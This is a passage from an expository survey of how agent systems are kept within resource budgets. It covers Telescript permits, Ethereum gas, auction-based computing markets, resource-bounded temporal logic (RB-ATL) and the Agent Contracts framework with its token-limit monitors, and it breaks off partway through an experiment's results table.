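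Telescript's shared allowance prevents this where the hosts are honest. Gray and colleagues use a similar method among machines that trust each other, such as those in one university department. Each agent carries a list of how much of each resource it may use and how much it has used so far, and the machines terminate it if it exceeds the group's total. If the network between them is suspect, each machine signs the list before sending the agent on. The signature shows which machine wrote the figures and that nobody altered them in transit, but that machine may have written false figures. A machine outside the group therefore has to ignore the list. For agents that visit such machines, the Dartmouth researchers proposed payment in electronic cash, which a host can't create by editing a record.

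In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, Tardo and Valente (1996), security specialists at General Magic, considered Telescript's protections sufficient for a first generation of applications, "subject to certain operating restrictions". Safely hosting any unfamiliar program remained a goal. General Magic later sold Telescript as part of a web-server package and then withdrew it from the market.

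Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also charges for each instruction a program runs, in a unit called gas. The person submitting a transaction sets a gas limit. The network takes the fee for the whole limit before the program starts and refunds the unused part afterwards. If the gas runs out, the network reverses every change the transaction made but keeps the fee. Telescript had no such general reversal, so an agent destroyed after buying theatre tickets but before ordering flowers could leave its owner with only the tickets. Ethereum can reverse only its own records, however, so an order already placed with a florist would still stand. Ethereum also depends less on any one host's honesty, because many computers run the same transaction and reject a result that doesn't match their own.

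## The Dartmouth market: agents that pay for computing time

A Telescript permit set an agent's allowance in advance. The Dartmouth researchers who proposed electronic cash for visits to untrusted machines also wanted prices to influence what agents did. If processor time costs more when demand is high, an agent whose task can wait may save money by slowing down or moving to another machine. The price at any moment determines how much computing the agent's budget buys.

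Markets in computing time are older than mobile agents. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) mentions a manual futures market in blocks of time on the PDP-1, an early computer that served one user at a time. *Incentive Engineering* (1988) recast processor scheduling as an auction. The Spawn system then ran such a market on a network.

### Spawn: an auction for idle machines

Waldspurger and colleagues built Spawn at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to use workstations that sat idle for much of the day. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of processor time, usually 60 seconds, and the winner had the machine to itself. Bids were sealed, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. A slice with a single bidder was free. A program called the resource manager killed any task that used more time than it had bought. Since a killed task couldn't restart,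 the current task got the first chance to buy the next slice at the going price.

A large computation could spread by starting subtasks on other machines. Its owner paid money to the top-level task, and each task decided how much to keep and how much to pass to each of its subtasks. No task could create or destroy money, so a computation couldn't gain funds by splitting into more parts. The money arrived as a steady income, which limited how fast a task could spend but not how much it spent in total. A stuck task could therefore continue until its owner cut off the income.

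The experiments used Monte Carlo simulations, which average the results of many random trials and are easy to divide among machines. On up to nine machines, Spawn ran about 90% as many trials per second as the same machines could have run without it. Tasks received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. Three tasks funded 3:2:1 on a simulated network of 64 machines received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. The match was looser on 36 machines, where a task with 62.5% of the money got 68% of the time.

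Prices also responded to demand. On six real machines, the average price doubled from 0.33 to 0.67 cents a second when a new task arrived with as much income as the two existing tasks combined. The new task had to wait 75 seconds for its first slice of computing time, which is a drawback for urgent work.

Prices in a single auction were much less steady. Waldspurger and colleagues examined one machine with three bidders who received $1, $2 and $3 per round and raised their bids as they saved. The price averaged $6 but swung between $3 and $8. Waldspurger's group suggested dropping the auction and dividing the processor continuously in proportion to funding. The Dartmouth researchers started with auctions and later moved to a similar rule.

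### Cash, banks and resource managers

In *Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents*, Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1998) gave each agent a fixed sum instead of an income. The user puts a few electronic bills in the agent's wallet, and the agent uses them to pay for processor time, memory, database searches and everything else it uses. An agent with an empty wallet can't continue. Bredin and colleagues expected hosts to send it home without payment, or at least to send its home machine a death notice.

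A bill is a few bytes of data giving the issuing bank, the amount and a unique number, with the bank's digital signature. A small number of banks issue bills and trust one another, and each agent needs to trust only its own bank. A payment works like this:

1. The buyer sends the seller a bill for the price. If it has only a larger bill, its bank can break that into smaller ones.
2. The seller sends the bill to its own bank, which passes it to the bank that issued it.
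3. The issuing bank checks the signature and records the bill as used, so any other copy is worthless.
4. The seller's bank gives the seller a new bill for the same amount.

These checks don't stop a dishonest host from reading a visiting agent's wallet and spending the bills itself, but the host could steal only what the agent was carrying.

Payment doesn't guarantee delivery. For large sums, or when the two agents distrust each other, both leave a deposit with a third agent, the arbiter. If one of them complains within an agreed time, the arbiter keeps the other's deposit. An agent gains nothing by complaining falsely, and the other may retaliate. But the arbiter doesn't investigate who is right, so an honest agent can lose its deposit if the other complains out of spite. The arbiter keeps a record so that a person can settle disputes.

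Every resource has a manager, a program that sets the price, collects the money and decides whether an agent may use the resource. The manager can refuse even an agent with plenty of money. The processor's manager also sets a maximum number of seconds and a maximum rate. The D'Agents system enforces the managers' decisions by intercepting the agent's sensitive commands.

In the prototype, a person set fixed prices. The researchers demonstrated it with a travelling salesperson whose agents visited vendors and bought sound clips. Fixed prices make planning easy, but a price that suits a weekday afternoon may leave the machine idle on Sunday morning, and nobody can store the unused processor time for later. Bredin and colleagues therefore turned to prices that change with demand, and in particular to the type of auction Spawn had used.

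### A second-price auction with three agents

Suppose three agents compete for the same minute of processor time. The minute is worth 10 cents to agent A, 7 cents to B and 4 cents to C.

| Bids | Winner | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bid their true values | A | 7 cents | A gains 3 cents |
| A bids 8 instead | A | 7 cents | A still gains 3 cents |
| A bids 6 instead | B | 6 cents | A gains nothing |
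| B bids 12 instead | B | 10 cents | B loses 3 cents |

A can't make the minute cheaper by lowering its bid, because the price is the highest bid from the other agents. A's own bid affects only whether A wins at that price. Winning benefits A only when the price is below 10 cents, and a bid of 10 cents wins when the price is below that and loses when it is above. The same reasoning applies to any value and any set of rival bids, so an agent needs no information about its rivals and saves the computing time it would otherwise spend on strategy.

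However, the argument assumes that the auction does not affect anything the agent does later. Suppose the machine sells another minute immediately afterwards, each agent needs only one, and no new bidders arrive. If A bids 5 in the first auction, B wins and leaves. A then competes only with C and pays 4 cents instead of 7. A therefore does better by bidding below its true value if the delay costs it less than 3 cents.

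Linked auctions cause a different problem. Suppose an agent needs a minute on one machine and then a database search on another, and the two together are worth 10 cents but either alone is worth nothing. If it bids 10 for the minute, it may win at 7 and then find that the search costs 5. It can then pay 12 cents in total for something worth 10, or give up and lose the 7 it has spent. An agent that knew the search would cost 5 would bid only 5 for the minute. The right bid depends on a forecast of the search's price, and the second-price rule was meant to make such forecasts unnecessary.

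Auctions can also leave poor agents waiting a long time. Bredin and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on an agent's average wait when agents make similar requests:

wait = (1 − ρ) / (ln ρ)²

Here ρ is the share of the machine's time taken by agents that bid more. The bound is about 1 unit of time when they take half of it, 9 units when they take 90%, and 99 units when they take 99%. In a simulation with eight agents, waits followed the predicted pattern, and the poorest agent left the market after a few purchases because the service was no longer worth the delay. Bredin and colleagues concluded that this auction "overly favors the wealthy clients".

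### Sharing a processor in proportion to bids

The next version of the market let agents share a machine. Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999), in *Mobile-Agent Planning in a Market-Oriented Environment*, had agents rent tickets, and an agent with a tenth of the tickets got a tenth of the processor. In 2000, Bredin, Maheswaran and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Formulation of Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, replaced the tickets with bids in dollars per second:

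speed = *c* × *u* / (*u* + *θ*)

Here *c* is the machine's full speed, *u* is the agent's bid and *θ* is the total of the other bids. The agent pays *u* for every second it stays. A job of size *q* therefore takes *q*(*u* + *θ*)/(*cu*) seconds and costs *q*(*u* + *θ*)/*c*.

Suppose a machine does 100 units of work per second, an agent has a job of 600 units, and the other agents bid 4 cents a second in total.

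| Agent's bid per second | Share of the machine | Time to finish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 20% | 30 seconds | 30 cents |
| 2 cents | 33% | 18 seconds | 36 cents |
| 4 cents | 50% | 12 seconds | 48 cents |
| 8 cents | 67% | 9 seconds | 72 cents |

Each increase in the bid buys less extra speed than the last. Lower bids save money, but the total cost stays above 24 cents, however long the job takes. An agent with 20 cents can't finish the job while the other bids stay at this level. If the other agents leave, the whole machine is free.

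Price is an unreliable guard against a runaway agent, because an agent stuck in a loop soon runs out of money on a busy machine but can loop forever without paying on an idle one. That may not matter if nobody else wants the machine, but it matters a great deal if each turn of the loop also calls a paid service. A minimum price would fix this.

Each agent's best bid depends on the others' bids. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own bid, and Bredin and colleagues proved that exactly one such equilibrium exists here when at least two agents can afford to bid. Agents rarely reached it by adjusting their bids in turn. Instead, each agent sends the machine three numbers that describe how it would respond to any level of competition, and the machine calculates everyone's bid. Agents must place some trust in the machine, since by overstating the competition it could serve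 an agent more slowly and collect its money for longer. The 1999 paper points out that agents can check a machine's published figures by measuring the speed they get.

### Planning a route under a budget

An agent with several stops has to decide where to go and how much to spend at each one. Choosing the best route under a budget is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of stops grows. With ten stops and eight possible machines for each, there are more than a billion routes. The Dartmouth agents therefore chose one stop at a time and used averages for the rest of the trip.

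If the route is already fixed, the agent divides its money best by making its bid at each stop proportional to the square root of the competing bids there. If the other agents bid four times as much at the second stop as at the first, the agent should bid twice as much at the second.

The 1999 simulation had 64 machines offering eight services. Agents that assumed conditions elsewhere resembled those at their current stop tended to bid too much early and run short later. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the agents' estimates of their job sizes by 2.2 when bidding, a factor they found by trial and error. With this correction, agents finished more than 97% of their trips until the load passed 85% of capacity. Knowing the current load of every machine improved the results only slightly.

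A simpler strategy was to go to the cheapest machine and bid as little as possible. When every agent did this, they all finished, but slowly, because they crowded onto a few machines and left the others empty. When only a quarter of the agents did it, the others could outbid them, and some could no longer finish.

In the 2000 simulation of 100 machines, agents with more money finished sooner than agents that had identical trips but less money. When demand exceeded what the network could supply, agents with less than the average budget got no service. Proportional sharing gives every bidder a share, but some agents couldn't afford to bid.

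### Whether prices reveal need

The case for the market is that it gives processor time to the tasks that need it most, without a central planner having to know which tasks those are. This works only if budgets reflect importance, because a bid depends on both an agent's need and its money. A company with a large budget can outbid a hospital for a minute of processor time, even if the hospital needs it more. In the Dartmouth simulations, leftover money was worthless to an agent once it had finished, so agents planned to spend everything. Their bids therefore reflected little beyond the size of their budgets and jobs.

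The owner is meant to express a task's importance by choosing the budget. Spawn's designers expected administrators to give users larger incomes for more important work. This is reasonable within one organisation, where somebody can compare the tasks, though it brings back part of the central planning the market was meant to avoid. It works less well between strangers. Bredin and colleagues thought it almost inevitable that people would exchange agent currency for ordinary money, and budgets would then partly reflect wealth.

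Agents also have to forecast their costs. The formulas in the 2000 paper assume that an agent knows exactly how large its jobs are, but language-model agents are far from knowing this. *Computational Markets to Regulate Mobile-Agent Systems* (Bredin, Maheswaran and colleagues, 2003) reports simulations in which agents still planned effectively when their estimates of job size contained errors. It also reports shorter average completion times than under traditional allocation. *Trading Risk In Mobile-Agent Computational Market*, by Bredin, Kotz and Rus, proposes options, which give an agent the right to buy computing time later at an agreed price. Options protect against price changes, but an agent that doesn't know whether it needs ten minutes or ten hours still doesn't know how many to buy.

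Finally, no agent should be able to dominate the market. A rich agent can occupy a machine and drive the others away. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* argues that limited funds also limit this kind of attack, and the 1999 paper adds that the host would profit from it. The host's profit doesn't help the agents that can't get in. Agents might also agree to keep their bids low, but each would have an incentive to break the agreement by bidding a little more. Bredin and colleagues expected such agreements to be hard to maintain among anonymous agents that seldom meet again.

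Despite these replies, computing markets of this kind remained mostly a research topic. In 2005, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that such projects recurred every few years but the idea had not caught on in practice.

### Virtual economies for present-day agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI assistants that act for different people. Suppose two assistants want the same hotel room for their users. One lets the other have the room in exchange for virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

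Tomašev and colleagues would give each user the same amount of this currency so that wealth no longer determines the outcome. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal funds bidding for resources. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. In an agent economy, the assistants would bid for things like processor time, access to data and priority in a queue.

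Even when users have equal funds, those with better assistants may get more from the auction. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. People without an assistant get nothing. Somebody could also open many accounts to collect many allowances, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. This proof would also strengthen the per-user budgets that protect a service against denial-of-wallet attacks, but it requires checking people's identities, which some systems do by scanning their eyes.

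The paper also proposes separating the agents' economy from the human one. Markets of fast-moving agents could fail much as the stock market did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might contain the damage. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and businesses. The exchange controls also matter for fairness, because equal starting funds don't stay equal for long if users can freely buy more of the currency. The Dartmouth researchers foresaw the same problem.

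*Virtual Agent Economies* is a proposal and reports no experiments of its own. It refers to Agent Exchange, a preliminary design for an auction platform modelled on the online advertising market. It also cites an early study in which repeated auctions between pairs of agents gave good results, as long as the agents considered how a concession now would affect them later.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) tested equal starting funds with actual language-model agents. It ran GPT and DeepSeek models in 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents and lasting 25 days. Every agent began with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day to stay active, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. Agents could earn new energy only by completing tasks, which a program verified, but they could also give energy to one another. The daily charge alone totals 75 units over the 25 days, and an agent that neither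 earned nor received energy would run out on the thirteenth day even if it never called its model. The charge per call was fixed, so the experiment tests how agents behave when thinking uses up energy they need. It does not test whether an auction would divide computing time well among them.

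## Resource-bounded logic: proving what a group of agents can achieve

Permits and markets limit agents while they run, but a designer may want to know beforehand whether a group of agents could finish a job on a given budget, or whether that budget would also let them do something the designer wants to prevent. In 2010 Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and colleagues introduced resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic (RB-ATL), which can express such questions precisely enough for a program to answer them. *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Agents* (Alechina 2015) gives the examples of patrolling robots that need energy to move and sensors that can send messages only while they have power.

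RB-ATL adds costs to alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed to describe what a group of agents can achieve regardless of what the others do.

### States, joint actions and costs

The designer first describes the system as a model with four parts:

- a finite set of states, such as "the fix is written but nobody has tested it"
- the actions open to each agent in each state, which always include doing nothing at no cost
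- the state that follows each joint action, where a joint action is one choice by every agent
- a cost vector for each action, with one number per resource, so that a call using 3,000 tokens and 20 seconds costs (3,000, 20)

A coalition is any group of agents that act together. Its strategy tells each member what to do next after any history of events. The logic then makes statements of this form:

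⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩ F goal

This means that coalition A has a strategy that always reaches the goal, whatever the agents outside A do, and never takes A's total use of any resource above the bound *b*. Other versions replace "F" (eventually) with a requirement to keep something true forever, or until something else happens.

Designers can combine these statements. *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two agents must be able to reach a position using at most 100 units of energy. From there, one of them must be able to stay in orbit without using any more energy. Until they arrive, they must always be able to abort the mission without using any energy.

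### Two agents and five units

Suppose a writer agent and a tester agent can release a software fix, and each action costs some units of money.

| State | Joint action that changes the state | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The writer writes the fix | 2 | Written |
| Written | The writer submits the fix while the tester tests it | 1 + 2 | Released |

The writer can reach the second state on its own, but it can't guarantee a release even with unlimited money, because the tester may do nothing. The tester can't leave the first state without the writer.

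A program called a model checker can work out what they can do together by working backwards from the goal. In "Released" they need nothing more. In "Written" they need 3 units, and in "Start" they need 2 more to write the fix, for a total of 5. The statement is therefore true for the pair with a bound of 5 and false with a bound of 4.

With 4 shared units, either agent could do its part, since the writer needs 3 and the tester 2, but they couldn't both do so. A resource limit can therefore also limit coordination, as long as the agents share it. If each agent had a separate cap of 4 units, both could do their parts and the release would go ahead.

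An operator who wants to prevent a release has to check what the coalition of all agents can achieve. The writer alone can't guarantee a release, but one is still possible if the tester happens to cooperate. If all the agents together can't reach "Released" with 4 units, no sequence of actions within that budget leads there.

### How checking grows with the number of resources

For plain ATL, the checking time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. With *r* resources that agents can only use up, Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, give a method whose time grows as

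(length of formula)^*r* × (number of transitions in the model)

A budget of 100 counts as 100 symbols here. The exponent arises because the method considers every smaller budget the coalition might have left. One resource with a budget of 100 could have 101 different amounts left, and three such resources give about a million combinations. Ye and Tan's four sample allowances for a single task give about 28 billion combinations if the designer counts single tokens and cents. Counting tokens in thousands reduces this to 28 million but makes the answer less exact.

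### When agents can also earn

Some actions produce resources, such as a robot recharging its battery or an agent selling a service. Alechina, Logan and colleagues extended the logic to cover these actions and called it RB±ATL. In RB±ATL, a coalition can produce resources and use them later, but it can't use more than it has and make up the shortfall afterwards.

Alechina and colleagues illustrate the change with two agents and two resources, which might be dollars and vouchers. Agent 1 can exchange a voucher for $2. After that, either agent 2 exchanges $1 for a new voucher, which returns the system to its starting state, or agent 1 pays $5 to reach the goal. Agent 1 needs to start with $3 and one voucher to reach the goal alone, but the two agents together need only the voucher. Each round leaves them with a voucher and one more dollar, so after three rounds they have $3 and a voucher, and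 agent 1's next exchange gives them the $5 they need.

The initial budget therefore does little to limit agents that can earn money. A limit on steps would work better in this case, because agent 1 needs only two steps with its own $3, while the pair needs eight steps without that money.

Checking is also harder when agents can earn resources, because they can repeat a loop that earns them any number of times. Each time a path returns to a state, the algorithm compares the coalition's resources with what it had there before. If some have grown and none has shrunk, the algorithm treats the growing ones as unlimited. If none has grown, it abandons that path when looking for a way to the goal. One of these cases always applies when there is only one resource, but with several, one may rise while another falls, and the search must continue.

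| Version | Worst case for the checker |
|---|---|
| No costs | Time proportional to the size of the model and formula |
| Agents only consume | Time grows with the *r*th power of the formula's length |
| Agents also produce, one resource | Memory grows polynomially |
| Agents also produce, a fixed number of resources | Time grows exponentially |
| Agents also produce, any number of resources | Time grows doubly exponentially |

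Alechina, Bulling and colleagues proved the last two results. Doubly exponential growth means something like 2 to the power 2^*n*, which is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and 18 quintillion when *n* is 6. Many models are much easier than the worst case, but no method can avoid this growth on every model.

### When no program can check every case

A type of question is decidable if some program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. All the versions in the table are decidable. But in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*, Bulling and Farwer studied several natural ways of adding resources and found that verification is usually undecidable unless the setting is bounded or otherwise restricted.

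The decidability result for RB±ATL relies on two restrictions, which Alechina and colleagues (2017) examine. One is that only the coalition has limited resources. A "yes" answer still holds if outsiders' money is limited too, because they could do less to interfere. A "no" may be too pessimistic, since real opponents might run out of money.

The other restriction is that agents receive fresh resources whenever they reconsider their strategy. In a statement such as "the agents can reach a state from which they can finish the job", finishing the job has its own budget. Real agents would have only what was left after reaching that state, so the designer has to choose the second budget carefully.

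A deadline can make checking easier. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) considers systems in which one resource, such as time, always decreases, so no run within the budget can go on forever. The paper gives simple checking algorithms for these systems, including one for a richer logic that is undecidable in general.

An operator may also want to calculate how much the agents need instead of testing one budget after another. *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL*, by Alechina, Demri and Logan, gives an algorithm for this, with the same doubly exponential worst case. With several resources, there may be more than one smallest sufficient budget. For example, a job might need either $3 and one hour or $1 and four hours.

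A recent descendant of RB-ATL also limits how complicated a strategy may be. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*. Strategies are short lists of rules, such as "if the villain is close, move away", and agents have a budget they can't refill. Goals can be partly achieved, with a score between 0 and 1. Aruta and colleagues added the logic to VITAMIN, an open-source model checker, and tried it on a simulated drone rescue. Checking takes polynomial time if the limits on cost and complexity are fixed. If those limits can vary, it is at least as hard as the route-planning problem that the Dartmouth agents faced.

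### Limits on reasoning

RB-ATL limits the resources agents use to act, but not those they use to reason. Fisher and Ghidini (1999) limited reasoning in *Programming Resource-Bounded Deliberative Agents*. The designer writes a logical description of an agent, and the computer runs it directly as the agent's program, which removes the risk that a programmer will implement it incorrectly. Standard logics of belief assume that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which could take unlimited time and memory to work out. Fisher and Ghidini instead divided beliefs among separate contexts so that the designer could control how far the agent reasons. Today's language models need limits on both actions and reasoning, because reasoning is often a large part of their cost.

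### Why language-model agents are hard to check

A proof in RB-ATL needs a complete list of states and actions, along with the resources each action uses and its result. A language-model agent's state includes all the text in its context, so the number of possible states is enormous. The agent can also write new programs, which adds actions that the designer didn't list, and the resources its actions will use are hard to predict. Even a correct proof shows only that a successful strategy exists, and the agent may not find it.

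Estimating costs cautiously solves part of the problem. The designer has to assume the highest possible cost for each action when proving that agents can finish within a budget, and the lowest when proving that they can't reach a forbidden state. Suppose a job takes ten calls, each costing between 1 cent and $2. A budget of $20 is certainly enough and one of 9 cents certainly isn't, but the designer can't prove either for a budget in between.

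Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking what language-model agents do. Methods that check a plan before it runs assumed a finite workflow known in advance, but most agents plan as they go. Two of the studies covered multiple agents, and neither used ATL. Dantas and colleagues also point out that agents usually can't see one another's reasoning. When agents have incomplete information but remember everything they have seen, checking ATL formulas is undecidable even without resource limits.

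Researchers have begun to use language models to make the logic easier to apply. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) trains models to turn plain-language requirements into ATL formulas and connects them to an existing model checker. This could help designers who don't know the logic, but only if the formulas mean what the designers intended. On one benchmark of translations into a planning language, Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% were grammatically valid but at most 34.2% had the right meaning. Checking translations automatically is also difficult. In the ATL study, the strongest proprietary models were the least reliable judges because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases.

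*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) has a language model propose simple strategies, which a model checker then tests. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The designer still has to supply an accurate model of the system.

Another approach is to estimate the model from recordings of an agent's earlier runs. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a monitor that learns how likely an agent is to move from one state to another and warns when trouble becomes likely. It reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in tests with household agents, which still completed 80.4% of their tasks. Such a model gives probabilities rather than proofs, and it may miss anything the agent hasn't done before.

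### Simpler guarantees

Some useful facts about an agent's spending need much less information. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, treats an agent's configuration as a small program and proves that a loop with a step limit must end, provided each call ends. Its cost is then at most

maximum number of steps × cost of the dearest call

Twenty steps at no more than 1 cent each can't cost more than 20 cents. The formula includes one paid call per step, so if an agent pays for both a model call and a tool call in a step, the designer has to add the two prices. The bound is loose when the history grows. In the hundred-step run described earlier, the last call costs $1.68 without caching, so the bound is $168, but the whole run costs about $89.

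Liu also built a tool that looks for faults such as a missing way to stop. It judged 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub to be incomplete, but only an estimated 54% of its warnings were correct when it read the configuration files alone. In many projects, the part reported missing was in the program code. When the tool read both, 96% to 100% of its warnings were correct on smaller samples. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searches agents' code for a similar fault, loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit.

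Other checks happen while the agents are running. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks individual messages between negotiating agents against fixed rules, on the grounds that full model checking is impractical for a live system. Checking in advance that sub-agents' budgets don't total more than their parent's is even easier, since it takes only arithmetic.

RB-ATL is better suited to a small, fixed process in which each action uses a known amount of resources, such as a purchase that one agent must order and another must approve. Language models could still write the messages at each step, as long as ordinary software controlled which actions were possible and enforced the shared budget.

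## Agent Contracts: a budget and a deadline for each task

A program can count the resources an agent uses and stop it at a limit, even if the agent plans as it goes and nobody can list all its possible states. Agent Contracts (Ye and Tan, January 2026) sets such limits for each task, along with a deadline and a standard for acceptable work. The framework doesn't prove that a task will fit its budget, but Ye and Tan suggest building on RB-ATL to prove this.

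### Contract Net: choosing who does the task

The framework extends an idea from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which described how a network of computers could share out work without a central controller. A computer with a task acts as the manager and announces the task to the others. Those that are free and suitable bid, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder.

In Smith's example, sensors spread over a large area map vehicle traffic. Computer 25 announces that it needs signals from area A and that bidders must have a sensor there. Computer 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and computer 25 awards it a contract to use two of them. A contractor can split its task and award subcontracts. The computer that awarded a contract can cancel it while the work is under way, which also ends any subcontracts.

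However, nothing in the contract limits how much computing the contractor may use. The "expiration time" in each announcement is the deadline for bids, not for the work. The contractor's record of the job has fields for the manager, task, results and subcontracts, but none for a budget. A manager can cancel a task that has run for too long, but only if it detects the overrun. The missing limit mattered less for Smith's computers, which worked together on one problem and didn't bill one another, than it does for agents that pay for every call.

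### The seven parts of a contract

Ye and Tan write a contract as *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ). The table shows the seven parts for an agent that reviews a proposed change to a program. The inputs, outputs and resource limits are Ye and Tan's sample values, and the other details are invented.

| Part | Terms for the code review |
|---|---|
| Inputs (*I*) | The name of the code repository and the number of the proposed change, which must be above zero |
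| Outputs (*O*) | A summary, a list of issues with their severity, and a decision to approve or reject; the agent must correctly identify 80% of the issues |
| Skills (*S*) | Reading files, running tests and searching the web |
| Resources (*R*) | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work, 10 web searches, 300 seconds of computing and $5.00 |
| Time (*T*) | Starts at 4:45 pm and lasts 15 minutes |
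| Success criteria (Φ) | The agent has reviewed every changed file (weight 0.5), met the 80% standard (0.3) and suggested a fix for each issue (0.2); it needs a total of 0.8 |
| Termination (Ψ) | The agent uses up any one resource, time runs out, somebody cancels the task or an error makes it impossible to continue |

A contract's list of skills is a permission, so the contract combines permissions with a budget, as a Telescript permit did. It also limits computing time and elapsed time separately, because an agent waiting for a slow server uses up its 15 minutes of elapsed time but not its 300 seconds of computing time.

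A Telescript permit had no equivalent of the success criteria. The agent succeeds if the weights of the conditions it has met add up to at least the threshold. Here it can skip the suggested fixes and still reach 0.8, but it must meet both of the other conditions. If the weights add up to 1, any condition whose weight is greater than 1 minus the threshold is compulsory.

The hard part is choosing conditions that a program can check. An operator can't tell whether an agent has found 80% of the issues in a new piece of code, because nobody has a complete list of them. The operator can only measure this on test cases with known issues and hope that the agent does equally well on real work. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses a similar contract for agents that write code, with conditions that are easier to check.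 The agent's output must pass a series of automatic checks, such as a style check followed by a test suite, and the task fails if any check does.

### From drafted to finished

A contract starts as a draft and ends in exactly one of four final states.

| State | When the contract enters it |
|---|---|
| Drafted | Somebody has written the terms, but work hasn't started |
| Active | Somebody activates the contract and the resources are available |
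| Fulfilled | The agent meets the success criteria |
| Violated | The agent's use of any resource reaches its limit |
| Expired | The time runs out |
| Terminated | Somebody cancels the contract from outside |

These conditions can overlap. An agent that finishes its work in the last of its ten rounds meets the success criteria and reaches a limit at the same moment. The program has to check for success first, or it will record finished work as a violation.

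A contract also cannot return from "violated" to "active". If an agent runs out of money just before finishing, the operator has to issue a new contract for it to continue. With Anthropic's agent software, an operator can instead raise the dollar cap and resume the run.

### Prompts and the outside monitor

Ye and Tan use both soft and hard enforcement. For the soft part, the agent's prompt includes a line with the amount used and the total, and the program updates this line during the task. They don't rely on it, because earlier research found that models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight.

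"Agent Contracts" suggests measuring how close an agent is to its limits with a single number, the largest share it has used of any limit. If the code reviewer has used 40% of its time, 45% of its tokens and eight of its ten web searches, the number is 80%, and the program might then issue a warning.

Hard enforcement comes from a monitor outside the agent, which adds up the agent's use after each action and halts it at a limit. The monitor needs no cooperation from the model. It works well for limits on rounds and outside calls, because the program can count these before allowing another one. Token limits are harder to enforce because a call's token count is available only after the call returns, so a single call can take the agent well past its budget.

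Suppose the code reviewer's first call reads 20,000 tokens. Each call writes 5,000 tokens, which the next call reads along with everything before it. The program caps each answer at 20,000 tokens.

| Call | Used before the call | Most the call could use | What it uses | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 |
| 3 | 55,000 | 50,000 | 35,000 | 90,000 |
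| 4 | 90,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 | 130,000 |

Before the fourth call, the agent has used 90,000 of its 100,000 tokens, so the monitor lets the call go ahead. It halts the agent afterwards, when the agent is 30,000 tokens over budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, with a team of research agents, the monitor halted an agent after it had used 56,000 tokens on a 40,000-token budget.

The excess is always less than the amount the last call used, so the problem is minor when a budget covers hundreds of calls and serious when it covers only a few. The monitor also can't protect a new contract from one enormous call, because it has nothing to count until that call is over.

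The program can avoid this by reserving the most a call could use before sending it. In the example, it would refuse the third call, because 55,000 plus 50,000 exceeds the budget. The agent would stay within its limit but stop with 45,000 tokens unused, even though the third call would have fitted. A better rule is to shorten the permitted answer. With 45,000 tokens left and 30,000 to read, the program can send the third call with a limit of 15,000 tokens on the answer, but the provider will cut the answer off if it needs more.

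*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) uses this kind of reservation to defend agents against attacks that inflate their token use. The program counts each request before sending it, limits the length of the answer, and keeps a separate token account for each subtask. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't create new subtasks with budgets of their own.

Reservation needs a good estimate of a call's cost. Khan's default method estimates the input from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. It reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. Ye and Tan would prefer providers to solve the problem by letting a program reserve tokens or interrupt a model mid-answer.

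### Code review with and without a contract

Ye and Tan tested contracts on two of Google's smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. Their code-review experiment used two agents and 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote a solution in Python, and the other ran it on test cases and either approved it or asked for a revision.

The agents attempted each problem twice. With a contract, they were limited to 50,000 tokens, six model calls and three rounds of revision, and their prompts showed what they had used. Without one, they had no token limit, up to six rounds and no budget information.

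| Average per problem | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
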